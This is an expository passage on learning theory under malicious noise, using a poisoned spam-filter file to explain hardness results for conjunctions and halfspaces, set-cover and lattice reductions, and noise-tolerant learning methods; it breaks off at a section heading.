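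The deterministic limits in the table therefore apply to data with heavy points, single inputs that make up a noticeable share of the distribution. Gaussian data has no heavy points, but spam does because campaigns send the same text many times. Blanc argues that in practice a learner can memorise the labels of heavy points. The corrupted file can't provide the right label when an email's labels are tied 500 to 500, but a trusted employee could by opening one copy.

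A hashed filter is less suitable if the attacker is targeting one particular email. All the limits above concern average error over fresh mail. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) studies an adversary who corrupts training data to cause a mistake on one chosen test input. Deterministic learners cannot give a useful guarantee against this adversary, but randomised ones can keep the excess error to about √(dη), which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. With d = 101, this bound is about 10% when one email in 10,000 is corrupted and exceeds 100% when 500 are. A company worried about one specific message would need a much lower corruption rate than a company that only wants good overall accuracy.

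## Why finding the best-fitting rule can be intractable

Most of the learners that reach these limits rely on an ERM oracle, so their practical value depends on how hard it is to find the best-fitting rule. On clean data this is easy for conjunctions. With 100 words there are 200 possible conditions ("refund" occurs, "refund" does not occur, and so on). The learner starts with all of them and deletes every condition that some spam email violates, which never removes a condition in the target rule.

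One forged spam email without the word "refund" can ruin this procedure, because it makes the learner drop the condition that "refund" must occur. On corrupted data, the learner has to decide which examples its rule may misclassify, and each decision affects the others. Trying all 3^100 conjunctions at a billion per second would take more than 10^31 years. Kearns and Li proved that an efficient proper learner cannot avoid this problem, because learning under malicious noise and finding a nearly best-fitting rule are equally hard, up to constant factors.

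### What a hardness reduction proves

The class P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Deciding whether some conjunction disagrees with at most 500 of these emails is in NP, because one pass through the file is enough to check any candidate. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Feldman (2006), in *Optimal Hardness Results for Maximizing Agreements with Monomials*, credits Angluin and Laird with first proving that finding the best-fitting conjunction is NP-hard when conjunctions can require words but not forbid them, and Kearns and Li with extending the result to all conjunctions.

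Such proofs work by reduction. They start with a problem already known to be NP-hard and give a fast procedure for converting any instance of it into a training set, so that a conjunction that fits the training set well can be used to solve the original instance. A fast algorithm for finding well-fitting conjunctions would therefore also solve the NP-hard problem quickly.

The conclusion depends on P and NP being different, which was still an open question in December 2026 (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). Basu and Sabin report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026) that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ.

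Some hardness results need stronger assumptions, which may be false. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that checking whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes exponential time in the worst case. If the result holds, every lower bound that assumes the hypothesis loses its support. NP-hardness results would still stand, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far slower than polynomial. Nothing changes for inputs of practical size either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

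NP-hardness also concerns worst cases as inputs grow. Computational Complexity notes that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could work well on the problems people care about. A company with 100 words might therefore find the best conjunction for its own file with an off-the-shelf optimiser. But it would have no guarantee that the optimiser would finish, and an attacker who writes part of the file may be able to make the search harder.

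### Fitting and learning are equally hard

Kearns and Li define the problem of minimising disagreements on a file with m positive and m negative examples. They score each rule as one plus the number of examples it misclassifies. An r-approximation algorithm always returns a rule from the class with a score at most r times the lowest possible.

An r-approximation algorithm gives a learner that tolerates a malicious noise rate of η = ε/(8r):

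1. The learner draws m examples from each source, where m is large enough that any rule with at most an ε/2 fraction of disagreements on each source has error below ε.
2. About 2ηm of the 2m examples are corrupt, and with high probability fewer than 4ηm are. The target disagrees only with corrupt examples, so the lowest possible cost is at most 4ηm.
3. The approximation algorithm returns a rule with at most 4rηm disagreements, which is (ε/2)m when η = ε/(8r).
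4. Even if all of these disagreements fall on one source, they make up at most a fraction ε/2 of its examples, so the rule's error is below ε.

For an error of 10%, an exact algorithm (r = 1) tolerates 1.25% noise by this argument, or 125 noisy emails in 10,000. An algorithm with r = 10 tolerates about 12.

The proof of the converse uses a learner that tolerates a noise rate of ε/r to find a nearly best-fitting rule for an arbitrary file. Suppose the file has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the best conjunction gets 100 of each wrong. The algorithm draws emails at random from the file and passes them to the learner. If the best conjunction were the target, a malicious adversary could have produced exactly this stream by replacing 2% of the genuine examples from each source with errors.

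If r = 3, the learner can handle 2% noise with ε set to 6%. Its rule then misclassifies at most 6% of the remaining 4,900 emails in each half, or 588 in total. It may also misclassify the 200 emails that the best conjunction gets wrong, for a total of at most 788, about four times the minimum. The right ε isn't known in advance, so the algorithm starts with ε = 1, halves it repeatedly, and keeps the rule with the fewest disagreements.

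Kearns and Li state the general result as a 2r-approximation. Counting these steps strictly gives about 4r in the worst case, when all the best rule's disagreements are in one half and the halving just misses the ideal ε. The difference is a constant factor, so it doesn't affect the conclusions.

The converse holds however the errors got into the data, so Kearns and Li's results extend to the stronger adversary who sees the whole sample before corrupting it.

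### Set cover inside a spam file

Kearns and Li use the set cover problem to show that minimising disagreements is hard for conjunctions. Each instance has a list of elements and a list of sets, each set with a weight. The task is to choose sets that together contain every element and have the smallest total weight. For example, if the elements are 1 to 4 and the sets are {1,2}, {3,4} and {2,3}, all with the same weight, the best choice is {1,2} and {3,4}. No other pair works, because element 1 is only in {1,2} and element 4 is only in {3,4}.

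The reduction turns each set into a word and each element into a legitimate email. The email for an element lacks word j exactly when set j contains that element. For example, element 1 is only in the first set, so its email lacks word 1 and contains words 2 and 3, which gives 011. A conjunction that requires word 1 therefore rejects this email. In general, a conjunction rejects all the legitimate emails exactly when the sets corresponding to its required words cover all the elements.

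The spam emails charge for each set used. For every set there is a spam email that lacks only that set's word, so a conjunction gets it wrong if it requires the word. The number of copies is the set's price. All other spam emails contain every word, which stops the learner from forbidding words, since any conjunction that forbids a word would reject almost all the spam. With 1,000 emails of each kind, the file could look like this:

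| Email stands for | Words 1, 2, 3 | Label | Copies | "1 and 2" | "1 and 3" | "1, 2 and 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element 1 | 011 | legitimate | 250 | right | right | right |
| Element 2 | 010 | legitimate | 250 | right | right | right |
| Element 3 | 100 | legitimate | 250 | right | right | right |
| Element 4 | 101 | legitimate | 250 | right | wrong | right |
| Price of {1,2} | 011 | spam | 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
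| Price of {3,4} | 101 | spam | 10 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Price of {2,3} | 110 | spam | 10 | right | wrong | wrong |
| No set | 111 | spam | 970 | right | right | right |
| Total wrong | | | | 20 | 270 | 30 |

The conjunction of words 1 and 2 encodes the minimum cover and makes the fewest mistakes. If this conjunction is the target, the 20 spam emails it rejects are forgeries, so the noise rate is 2% on the spam source and zero on the legitimate source.

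For a larger instance, the algorithm runs the learner with ε at most one divided by the number of elements. Accepting even one kind of legitimate email would then break the error guarantee, so the output has to encode a cover. The guarantee on spam limits the cover's cost. Kearns and Li prove that a learner for conjunctions over n words that outputs a conjunction and tolerates a noise rate of ε/r(n) can be used to find covers that cost at most 2r(n) times the minimum. The example is too small to be hard because it has only two possible covers to compare, which cost 20 and 30.

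The connection is also useful for designing learners. Each condition in a conjunction rules out some legitimate emails but also wrongly rejects some spam. Kearns and Li's learner greedily adds the condition that wrongly rejects the least spam per newly excluded legitimate email, until it has excluded nearly all the legitimate emails. For conjunctions with at most s conditions, it tolerates noise of order ε/(s log((s log n)/ε)), which depends only weakly on the number of irrelevant words. But with five conditions, 100 words, 10% error and 99% confidence, their constants give a tolerable noise rate of at most about 0.04%, or four emails in 10,000. For long conjunctions, a generic method that reruns a learner designed for noise-free data can tolerate more noise.

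### From a missing algorithm to a proof

When Kearns and Li published the reduction in 1993, the best known method for set cover was the greedy algorithm, whose covers can be about ln m times the minimum size for m elements. The reduction therefore implied that a learner with r(n) much smaller than log n would be a breakthrough, but nobody had ruled one out.

Later work showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate set cover much better than the greedy algorithm does, unless P = NP. Melder (2021), in *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results*, traces the results to Carsten Lund and Mihalis Yannakakis, who showed in 1994 that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate set cover within c log m for any c below 1/4, unless algorithms only slightly slower than polynomial can solve every problem in NP. Uriel Feige raised the factor to (1 − γ) ln m for any γ > 0, also under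 an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved that approximation within this factor is NP-hard.

Lund and Yannakakis's proof converts a logical formula into a set cover instance. The instance needs only K sets if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and at least c log m times as many if none does. An algorithm with an approximation factor better than c log m could tell the two cases apart, and so decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

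The instance comes from an interactive proof, in which a verifier asks each of two provers a random question about the formula and checks whether their answers are compatible. The instance has a set for each possible answer to each question and a block of elements for each random choice the verifier can make. Two sets for compatible answers together cover a block, but covering the block without a compatible pair takes many sets. A small cover of the whole instance therefore exists only if the provers have answers that nearly always satisfy the verifier.

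In the set cover theorems, the factor is the logarithm of the number of elements, which become legitimate emails in the spam filter problem. Kearns and Li's r(n) depends instead on the number of sets, which become words. An instance with a million sets and ten elements would give a factor of only ln 10, however many words the file had. The factor is still logarithmic in the number of words if the number of elements m is at least some fixed power of the number of sets n. If m is the cube root of n, for example, ln m equals (1/3) ln n. According to Feldman, minimising disagreements with a conjunction is NP-hard to approximate within c log n for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables (here, words). The logarithm therefore carries over to spam filters, though without the exact constant from Dinur and Steurer's theorem.

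It follows that, if randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems efficiently, no efficient learner that outputs conjunctions can tolerate a noise rate of ε/r(n) when r(n) grows more slowly than log n. The assumption covers randomised algorithms because learners may use randomness. The information-theoretic limit, ε/(1 + ε), does not depend on the number of words.

The problem remains NP-hard even if a company accepts 10% error. Kearns and Li's reduction doesn't show this, because it needs a learner that can reach an error below one divided by the number of elements. Feldman shows it with a direct reduction that doesn't go through set cover. For balanced files, it is NP-hard to tell whether some conjunction fits 95% of the emails or none fits even 51%, which is barely better than the 50% fit from labelling everything spam.

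An efficient conjunction learner could distinguish these files even if it guaranteed only 45% error or less under 5% malicious noise. If some conjunction fits 95% of the file, the other 5% counts as noise, and the learner returns a conjunction that fits at least 55% of the emails the first one fits, or about 52% of the whole file.

Feldman's construction uses groups of k words. Every legitimate email lacks exactly one word from each group, while all the words in a group are missing from the same 1/k of the spam. A conjunction that requires every word in a group therefore rejects all the legitimate mail and only 1/k of the spam. One that mixes words from different groups rejects about the same share of both, so it does little better than guessing. The full reduction links the groups to the answers in an interactive proof, which makes finding words that belong together as hard as finding consistent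 answers.

Under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, Feldman also shows that no efficient algorithm can approximate the minimum number of disagreements within a factor of 2^(c√(log n)), which eventually exceeds any power of log n. By Kearns and Li's equivalence, the noise rate that an efficient conjunction learner can tolerate must shrink at least as fast as this factor grows, up to constants.

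### When counting is enough

Some classes can be learned efficiently despite noise. A symmetric function depends only on how many of the listed words occur in an email, not which ones. "Spam if more than ten of these suspicious words occur" is symmetric, as is any other rule that assigns a label to each count from 0 to 100. There are 2^101 of these rules. The class has a VC dimension of 101, nearly the same as the 100 for conjunctions over the same words, but Kearns and Li give a fast, noise-tolerant learner for symmetric functions.

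The learner groups the emails by how many of the words they contain and gives each group its majority label. Suppose 85 emails contain exactly seven of the words, with 60 marked spam and 25 marked legitimate. If the target is symmetric, all genuine emails in this group have the same label, so at least 25 of the 85 are corrupt. The learner labels the group spam and disagrees with the file on 25 emails. The same reasoning applies to every group, so the learner's total disagreements with the file cannot exceed the number of corrupt emails.

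Kearns and Li show that this learner tolerates a noise rate of ε/8 with a sample size of order (1/ε) ln(1/δ) + n/ε, which is within a constant factor of what clean data requires. The constant 8 comes from their analysis. No symmetric rule disagrees with fewer emails than the majority labels do, so the learner performs exact ERM in a single pass. With enough data, it therefore reaches the deterministic limit of 5.26% error at 5% noise.

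The same method works for any class whose rules are constant on a small number of known groups, such as a filter that decides only by the sender's country. The learner can choose the label for each group separately. With conjunctions, however, requiring "refund" excludes every email without that word, so the benefit of adding another condition depends on which emails "refund" has already excluded.

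### Where the output format matters

The hardness results for conjunctions apply only to learners that must output a conjunction. The reduction from set cover uses the words that the conjunction requires to identify the chosen sets. A lookup table that stores a label for each training email doesn't require any particular words, so the reduction can't get a cover from it.

Kearns and Li's hard files are easy for a learner that may return a lookup table. A set cover instance with m elements and n sets produces at most m + n + 1 distinct emails, so the learner can give each one its majority label. This takes polynomial time and does as well as ERM over every possible labelling. A lookup table would be useless on real mail, where most emails are new. But because it works on these files, proving hardness for learners that may output any rule requires a different argument.

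## Hardness of learning halfspaces and conjunctions on arbitrary data

A learner for conjunctions could try to get around these results by returning a halfspace. Every conjunction can be written as a halfspace in which each required word has weight 1, each forbidden word has weight −1, and an email is labeled spam when its total reaches the number of required words. Halfspaces are also easy to learn from clean data. Each training email gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights and threshold, since a spam email's total must reach the threshold and a legitimate email's must fall short of it. Linear programming finds weights and a threshold that satisfy all 10,000 inequalities in polynomial time.

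One forged copy of a spam email, marked legitimate, makes the system of inequalities unsolvable. The learner must then choose which inequalities to leave unsatisfied, and there are more than 10^860 ways to choose 500 out of 10,000. The difficulty appears as the number of features grows. With a single feature, such as message length, the learner could sort the emails and try every cutoff. Bun and Steinke (2014), in *Weighted Polynomial Approximations*, note that ERM is efficient for such one-feature thresholds under any distribution.

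### From wrong labels to forged emails

Most hardness results for noisy halfspaces concern agnostic noise, where only labels are wrong. They carry over to malicious noise if the learner must work for every input distribution.

Suppose the best halfspace, c, disagrees with 1% of the labels from a source of labelled emails. It labels the other 99% of emails correctly, and as inputs these follow some distribution D′, which is the original distribution with certain kinds of mail made rarer.

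Drawing an email from this source is therefore the same as drawing a correctly labelled email from D′ with probability 99% and one from the contradicting part with probability 1%. This is malicious noise at a rate of 1%, with target c and input distribution D′. The adversary doesn't need to be clever or see the sample, because it sends random emails from the contradicting part.

A malicious-noise learner with error ε must now return a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of D′. For a general noise rate η, the rule agrees with the source's labels on at least

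(1 − η)(1 − ε)

of all emails. At η = 1% and ε = 45% this is 54%. That looks like a poor result, but for large problems the theorems below rule out even 51%.

At η = 5%, the formula directly excludes errors below about 47%, and applying it at lower and lower noise rates excludes every fixed error below 50%, the error of random guessing. The limits at lower rates carry over because a learner that guarantees some error at 5% noise must guarantee the same error at 0.1%, since the adversary can choose not to corrupt examples it controls. The same limits apply to nasty noise, which is at least as hard.

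The argument fails when the input distribution is known. If the original inputs are Gaussian, removing the contradicting emails generally leaves a distribution D′ that is not Gaussian, so the guarantees of a learner for Gaussian inputs don't apply to D′. Some hardness results still hold on Gaussian data, but they need separate proofs.

The argument is also useful only when the agnostic result holds at low noise, and some well-known results do not. Bun and Steinke cite a proof that agnostic learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas from clean data. A DNF formula accepts an example when at least one of its conjunctions does. Suppose half of all mail is spam and the target is a DNF formula with 50 conjunctions. At least one conjunction accepts 2% or more of the spam, and none accepts any legitimate mail, so that conjunction agrees with at least 51% of the labels. An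 agnostic learner that nearly matched it would do slightly better than guessing, and a standard technique called boosting can turn that slight edge into an accurate rule. Nobody knew an efficient way to learn DNF formulas, so this was evidence of hardness. But the best rule here may contradict 49% of the labels, and no learner can do anything useful against 49% malicious noise, so the result is not evidence that learning is hard when 5% of a file is corrupted.

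### Learners that must output a halfspace

In 2006 two groups proved that learning halfspaces is hard for proper learners even at low noise. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved this for yes/no features, as in the spam filter. Vitaly Feldman, Parikshit Gopalan, Subhash Khot and Ashok Kumar Ponnuswami proved a similar theorem for features that take rational values. Both theorems hold for any fixed positive share of wrong labels and rule out any fixed improvement on 50% agreement. For example, even if some halfspace fits 99% of a file, finding one that fits 51% is NP-hard.

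As with conjunctions, a proper learner that achieves 45% error under 1% malicious noise would solve the problem. Mixing several halfspaces doesn't help, because at least one of them agrees with the labels as often as the mixture does on average.

These theorems leave open an easier task, in which the target is a conjunction, a much simpler rule, and the learner may return any halfspace. Feldman, Guruswami, Raghavendra and Yi Wu showed in 2009 that this task is also hard. When some conjunction fits 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that fits 51%, and the same holds for any other fixed percentages below 100% and above 50%, respectively. Their theorem implies Guruswami and Raghavendra's, since every conjunction is a halfspace. It also extends Feldman's earlier result on conjunctions to the output of most linear methods in practical use, including the Perceptron, logistic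 regression and linear support vector machines.

A company willing to deploy a neural network or a vote among several filters does not need a halfspace. For that company, the NP-hardness results are a reason to be wary of a particular family of methods.

### Learners that may output anything

Proving hardness for learners that may output any hypothesis requires a different kind of proof. It constructs examples that, under a hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish from examples with random labels. No rule can predict fresh random labels better than chance, so an efficient learner that predicted the constructed labels well could distinguish the two cases, contradicting the assumption.

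A proof that learning is hard even for improper learners starts from a problem that is hard on random instances, whereas P ≠ NP only implies that some instances are hard. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2023) cites evidence that P ≠ NP alone may never be enough for such a proof.

In 2016, Amit Daniely gave the first strong result of this kind for halfspaces at low noise. It relies on an assumption about long lists of random parity equations, each giving whether an even or odd number of certain yes/no variables are "yes". If some assignment satisfies every equation, Gaussian elimination quickly finds a solution. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random list from one where some assignment satisfies almost all the equations. Under this assumption, no efficient learner for halfspaces, whatever it outputs, can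 beat 50% error by even an inverse polynomial in the number of features. This holds even when all the features are yes/no and the best halfspace has any fixed positive error, however small.

Tiegel proves hardness for the same accuracy under an assumption about lattices. With M features, the problem remains hard even when the best halfspace's error is as small as exp(−(log M)^(1−c)), for a constant c between 0 and 1. This bound shrinks to zero as M grows, but more slowly than any power of 1/M. For a million features and c = 1/2, it is about 2.4%, ignoring constants. Efficient learners exist when the best error is of order (log M)/M, about 0.0014% for a million features. Tiegel's result also rules out learners that take somewhat more than polynomial time, up to about M^((log M)^c).

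At about the same time, Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane, Pasin Manurangsi and Lisheng Ren used lattices to prove hardness for Massart noise, a more restrained kind of label noise. They show that no efficient learner can achieve error below a constant multiple of the highest flip probability, even when the overall share of flipped labels is far smaller. For malicious noise, this rules out only error below some constant, whereas Tiegel rules out any error below 50%. The result is important because it holds even when the adversary has so little power.

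| Result | Target and features | Error of the best rule | Error ruled out | Output | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guruswami and Raghavendra | halfspace, yes/no | any fixed positive share | any fixed value below 50% | halfspace | P ≠ NP |
| Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami | halfspace, rational | any fixed positive share | any fixed value below 50% | halfspace | P ≠ NP |
| Feldman, Guruswami, Raghavendra and Wu | conjunction, yes/no | any fixed positive share | any fixed value below 50% | halfspace | P ≠ NP |
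| Daniely | halfspace, yes/no | any fixed positive share | 50% minus an inverse polynomial | anything | random parity equations |
| Tiegel | halfspace, real | exp(−(log M)^(1−c)) | 50% minus an inverse polynomial | anything | worst-case lattices |
| Diakonikolas, Kane, Manurangsi and Ren | halfspace, real, Massart noise | shrinks as features are added | a constant multiple of the highest flip probability | anything | learning with errors |

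For randomised learners, "P ≠ NP" in the table must again cover randomised algorithms.

None of these theorems rules out an efficient learner for conjunctions that returns something other than a halfspace. Daniely's and Tiegel's results for halfspaces apply to every kind of hypothesis, including randomised ones, since one can toss the coins and count how often the resulting labels match those of fresh examples. Blanc's malicious-noise learner, which makes only polynomially many oracle calls, therefore can't have an efficient oracle for halfspaces if either assumption is true.

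Suppose a vendor claims to offer the company a polynomial-time halfspace learner that tolerates 5% malicious noise, keeps its error below 10% for any number of features, and requires no assumptions about the mail. No such learner exists under Daniely's or Tiegel's assumption. The guarantee must therefore contain a restriction, and the company should check whether it relies on an oracle, a tolerable noise rate that falls as features are added, or a condition on the input distribution.

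Bun and Steinke report a proof by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that halfspaces stay hard to learn even when the data has a large margin, meaning that no input lies close to the boundary. Conditions on the shape of the distribution have helped more. The main method known in 2014 fitted a polynomial to the labels and predicted spam wherever the polynomial was large enough. It works for log-concave distributions, which include the Gaussian and the Laplace. Bun and Steinke prove that it fails once the tails are even slightly heavier, for instance when the density is proportional to exp(−|x|^0.99), because polynomials of any degree then cannot approximate a threshold to arbitrary accuracy. The proof limits only this method, since sorting still learns a one-feature threshold under such a distribution.

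### How a lattice hides a halfspace

A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions, formed by adding integer multiples of n basis vectors. The basis vectors may be long and nearly parallel, which can make the lattice's short vectors hard to find. Tiegel's result assumes that one of two approximation problems is hard. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether a lattice's shortest nonzero vector is below a given length or longer than that by at least a polynomial factor. SIVP is the problem of finding n linearly independent lattice vectors whose lengths are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible.

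Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang had already linked these problems to a statistical one called continuous learning with errors. It draws a Gaussian point y in n dimensions and a number

z = γ⟨w, y⟩ + e mod 1,

where w is a hidden direction, ⟨w, y⟩ is the point's position along it, γ is a scale factor and e is a little noise. Taking the result "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The task is to distinguish these pairs (y, z) from pairs in which z is simply a random number between 0 and 1. An efficient algorithm for the task would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP and SIVP.

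Tiegel converts the pairs into a labelled training set:

1. Select points with z close to 0 and label them spam. They lie in thin parallel slabs, spaced 1/γ apart along w.
2. Select points with z close to 1/2 and label them legitimate. Their slabs lie halfway between the spam slabs.
3. Mix the two kinds in equal numbers, and trim the slabs slightly so that they never overlap.
4. Replace each point's n coordinates with all products of up to 4ℓ coordinates, for a suitable number ℓ. These products are the M features that the learner sees.

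If z had been random from the start, the same steps would have produced Gaussian points with no slab structure and labels chosen by fair coin flips, and no rule could match more than half of fresh labels on average. A learner that reliably reached 54% agreement on the slabs would distinguish the two cases, because chance agreement on 10,000 fresh examples varies by only about half a percentage point. Efficient learners therefore cannot do noticeably better than guessing unless the lattice problems are easy.

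Someone who knows w can do far better with a polynomial in the position along w. The polynomial can change sign between neighbouring slabs, and degree 4ℓ is enough to classify the central 4ℓ + 1 slabs correctly. It stays positive on the slabs further out, so it labels them all spam and misclassifies the legitimate ones. Gaussian points rarely fall that far out, so the error is roughly exp(−ℓ²/γ²). The polynomial is a weighted sum of products of at most 4ℓ coordinates, so its sign is a halfspace on the new features.

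In the malicious-noise version, the adversary sends points from the outer legitimate slabs. Each input has the same label every time it occurs, so checking for duplicates with contradictory labels, which would catch a cruder attack, finds nothing.

The construction requires γ to be at least 2√n, so ℓ must be at least of order √n to make the error small, and M is then roughly n^√n or larger. A learner that runs in time polynomial in M could take about 2^(√n log n) steps, up to constants in the exponent, so it contradicts the hardness assumption only if the lattice problem is assumed to take longer than that. Tiegel therefore assumes that no algorithm solves the lattice problem in 2^(n^δ) steps for any δ below 1, which is stronger than assuming superpolynomial hardness.

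Starting from dimension 100, the construction needs more than 10^50 features to bring the best halfspace's error down to 1%, so the theorem does not rule out a fast method for a filter with 100 words.

### The lattice attacks of 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, found by an internal research version of its Claude model. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an independent panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm attacks structured lattices, specifically module lattices over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. These lattices have an algebraic symmetry that gives them a short description. In the simplest case, shifting a lattice vector's coordinates by one place and changing the sign of the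 coordinate that wraps around gives another vector in the lattice. Ryan explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that cryptographers use this structure for efficiency and that generic lattices lack it.

For a fixed number of structured blocks of size n, the attack takes about n^(O(log n)) steps, which is slightly more than polynomial and far less than exponential. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that the structured problems Ring-LWE and Module-LWE can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. CIRG makes a narrower claim, about "some versions" of them. Neither Ryan nor CIRG sees a practical threat to deployed encryption, because the attack would need more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest standard key sizes.

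That reassurance would not apply to a theorem about learning. Tiegel's result is asymptotic, so even an impractical algorithm would refute its assumption if the running time grew slowly enough. If the new attack worked on all lattices, it would take n^(O(log n)) steps, far fewer than the 2^(√n log n) that the reduction requires.

But the learning results use unstructured lattices. Tiegel's definitions of GapSVP and SIVP allow any full-rank lattice, without requiring algebraic symmetry. The assumption is also worst-case, meaning that no fast algorithm works for every lattice, so a fast algorithm for a special family does not contradict it. The hardness proof for Massart noise starts from ordinary learning with errors, the problem of telling noisy linear equations from random ones, which also lacks the ring structure.

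Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems and no better classical attack on either kind. CIRG regards this as "meaningful evidence" that unstructured systems can withstand quantum computers. But a failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists, and CIRG was judging encryption schemes, whose security also depends on their parameters.

Anthropic released three other papers the same day and says they increase its confidence in unstructured lattices. Their titles appear in a Chinese account of the release by 每日天使 (2026), *人类最强加密防线被破解？*. One paper reduces finding approximately shortest vectors to SIVP and, by a quantum reduction, to GapSVP and learning with errors, so an algorithm for any of those problems would also find short vectors. If the reduction loses only polynomial factors, Tiegel's assumption would follow from the hardness of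 a more basic search problem, which would also support the hardness of learning halfspaces. Another paper proves that SIVP and learning with errors are equivalent for quantum algorithms at small noise rates. The last builds public-key encryption from GapSVP without quantum reductions, which matters less for learning.

Learning halfspaces could remain hard for classical computers even if a quantum algorithm could solve the problems on unstructured lattices. Aparna Gupte, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan found a classical reduction to continuous learning with errors. Tiegel notes that, for some parameter settings, the hardness result only requires assuming that the lattice problems are hard for classical algorithms.

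None of these theorems assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation in October affects them less than one might expect. Anthropic published its own proof a day after OpenAI's announcement. The algorithm in Anthropic (2026), *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, counts the satisfying assignments of a formula in subexponential time, and a computer has checked the proof. A subexponential algorithm contradicts neither Daniely's assumption about parity equations nor P ≠ NP.

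Lattice assumptions are more vulnerable to attack, since Tiegel's requires nearly exponential hardness. CIRG mentions recent classical attacks that use OpenAI's refutation and run in slightly subexponential time, though again only on structured lattices. An attack that took 2^(n/log n) steps on every lattice would still be compatible with Tiegel's assumption, because for large n this exceeds 2^(n^δ) for every δ below 1. An algorithm for arbitrary lattices would have to reduce the exponent to about √n to undermine the reduction entirely.

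## Making a noise-free learner tolerate a little corruption

Under Daniely's or Tiegel's assumption, no efficient learner for halfspaces can tolerate a fixed noise rate on every input distribution. Those theorems do not rule out learners that tolerate a noise rate that shrinks as the problem gets harder, and several exist. Most reuse algorithms designed for clean data, and they tolerate far less than 5% corruption.

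### Running the learner until a sample is clean

The simplest way to handle noise is to hope that the sample contains none. A learner that needs s examples has a fair chance of avoiding the adversary if η is at most about 1/s. For s = 1,000, that is a noise rate of 0.1%, at which 37% of samples are untouched. Kearns and Li get more out of the same learner by running it many times:

1. Take a learner for clean data, and let s be the number of examples it needs to reach error ε/8 with probability one half.
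2. Run it r times, each time on s fresh examples from the noisy source.
3. Draw another set of noisy examples and count how many of them each of the r rules gets wrong.
4. Output the rule with the fewest disagreements.

A run contains no corrupted examples with probability (1 − η)^s, which is close to e^(−ηs). At η = (ln s)/s this is about 1/s. With s = 1,000 the noise rate can therefore be about 0.7%, and roughly one run in 1,000 is clean. The learner succeeds on at least half of its clean runs, so about 11,700 runs are enough to be more than 99% sure of at least one good rule. (Kearns and Li use a cruder bound of 1/s² for the chance of a clean run, so their proof asks for about 11 million.)

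Step 3 finds a good rule using only noisy data, without knowing which run was clean, provided that η is also at most ε/8. On average, a rule with error ε/8 then disagrees with at most ε/4 of the noisy examples, while a rule with error above ε disagrees with more than 3ε/4 of them, even if it agrees with every forgery. For a target error of 10%, these figures are 2.5% and 7.5%, and about 3,600 test emails from each source are enough to tell the two cases apart for all 11,700 rules.

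Blanc and colleagues combine the two conditions by giving the tolerable noise rate as the smaller of ε and (ln s)/s, up to a constant, where s is the sample size. For rich classes, (ln s)/s is smaller because every learner needs a sample size at least proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε.

Extra runs cannot raise the tolerable noise rate much further, because the number of runs needed grows like e^(ηs). With s = 1,000, if the noise doubles to 1.4%, only about one run in a million is clean. At 5%, it is one in 2 × 10^22. To tolerate 5% noise by this method, a learner could use only about 90 examples, and the condition η ≤ ε/8 would still keep the error bound at 40% or more. By the counting formula, 90 examples are enough for a class of about 45 rules, few enough that a company could try them all.

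### What this gives for conjunctions and halfspaces

If the original learner uses as few examples as possible, the conversion tolerates noise of order (ε/d) ln(d/ε) for a class of VC dimension d. For conjunctions over n words, Kearns and Li obtain a rate of (ε/n) ln(n/ε). This is a logarithmic factor better than Valiant's noise-tolerant algorithm, which trains only on positive examples and so cannot tolerate more than ε/(n − 1). For halfspaces, Shen attributes a rate of order ε/d to Kearns and Li's analysis.

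The constants matter for the spam filter. With 100 words and a target error of 10%, each run has to reach an error of 1.25%, which takes about 8,800 emails by the counting formula. The company's file is barely large enough for one such run. The tolerable noise rate is then about 0.1%, or ten emails in 10,000. At that rate the procedure still takes polynomial time, but it needs about 100,000 runs on fresh data, or nearly 900 million emails in total.

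The conversion's main attraction is that it works for any class with an efficient noise-free learner, whatever that learner does internally. *Noise Tolerant Algorithms for Learning and Searching* (Aslam, 1995) develops a less automatic alternative based on Michael Kearns's statistical query model. A learner in this model receives approximate answers to queries such as "what fraction of emails are spam and lack the word 'refund'?", not individual emails. An adversary who controls a fraction η of the sample can shift each answer by at most about η, so the learner withstands the attack if it can tolerate errors somewhat larger than η.

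Aslam shows that every class with an efficient statistical query learner can be learned at a noise rate proportional to ε, up to logarithmic factors, although this rate may still fall as features are added. The approach requires redesigning each noise-free learner by hand to use statistical queries, which is sometimes impossible. For example, parity functions, the even-or-odd rules behind Daniely's assumption, have a fast learner on clean data but no efficient statistical query learner. Running the clean-data learner repeatedly still works for them.

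### Conjunctions with only a few conditions

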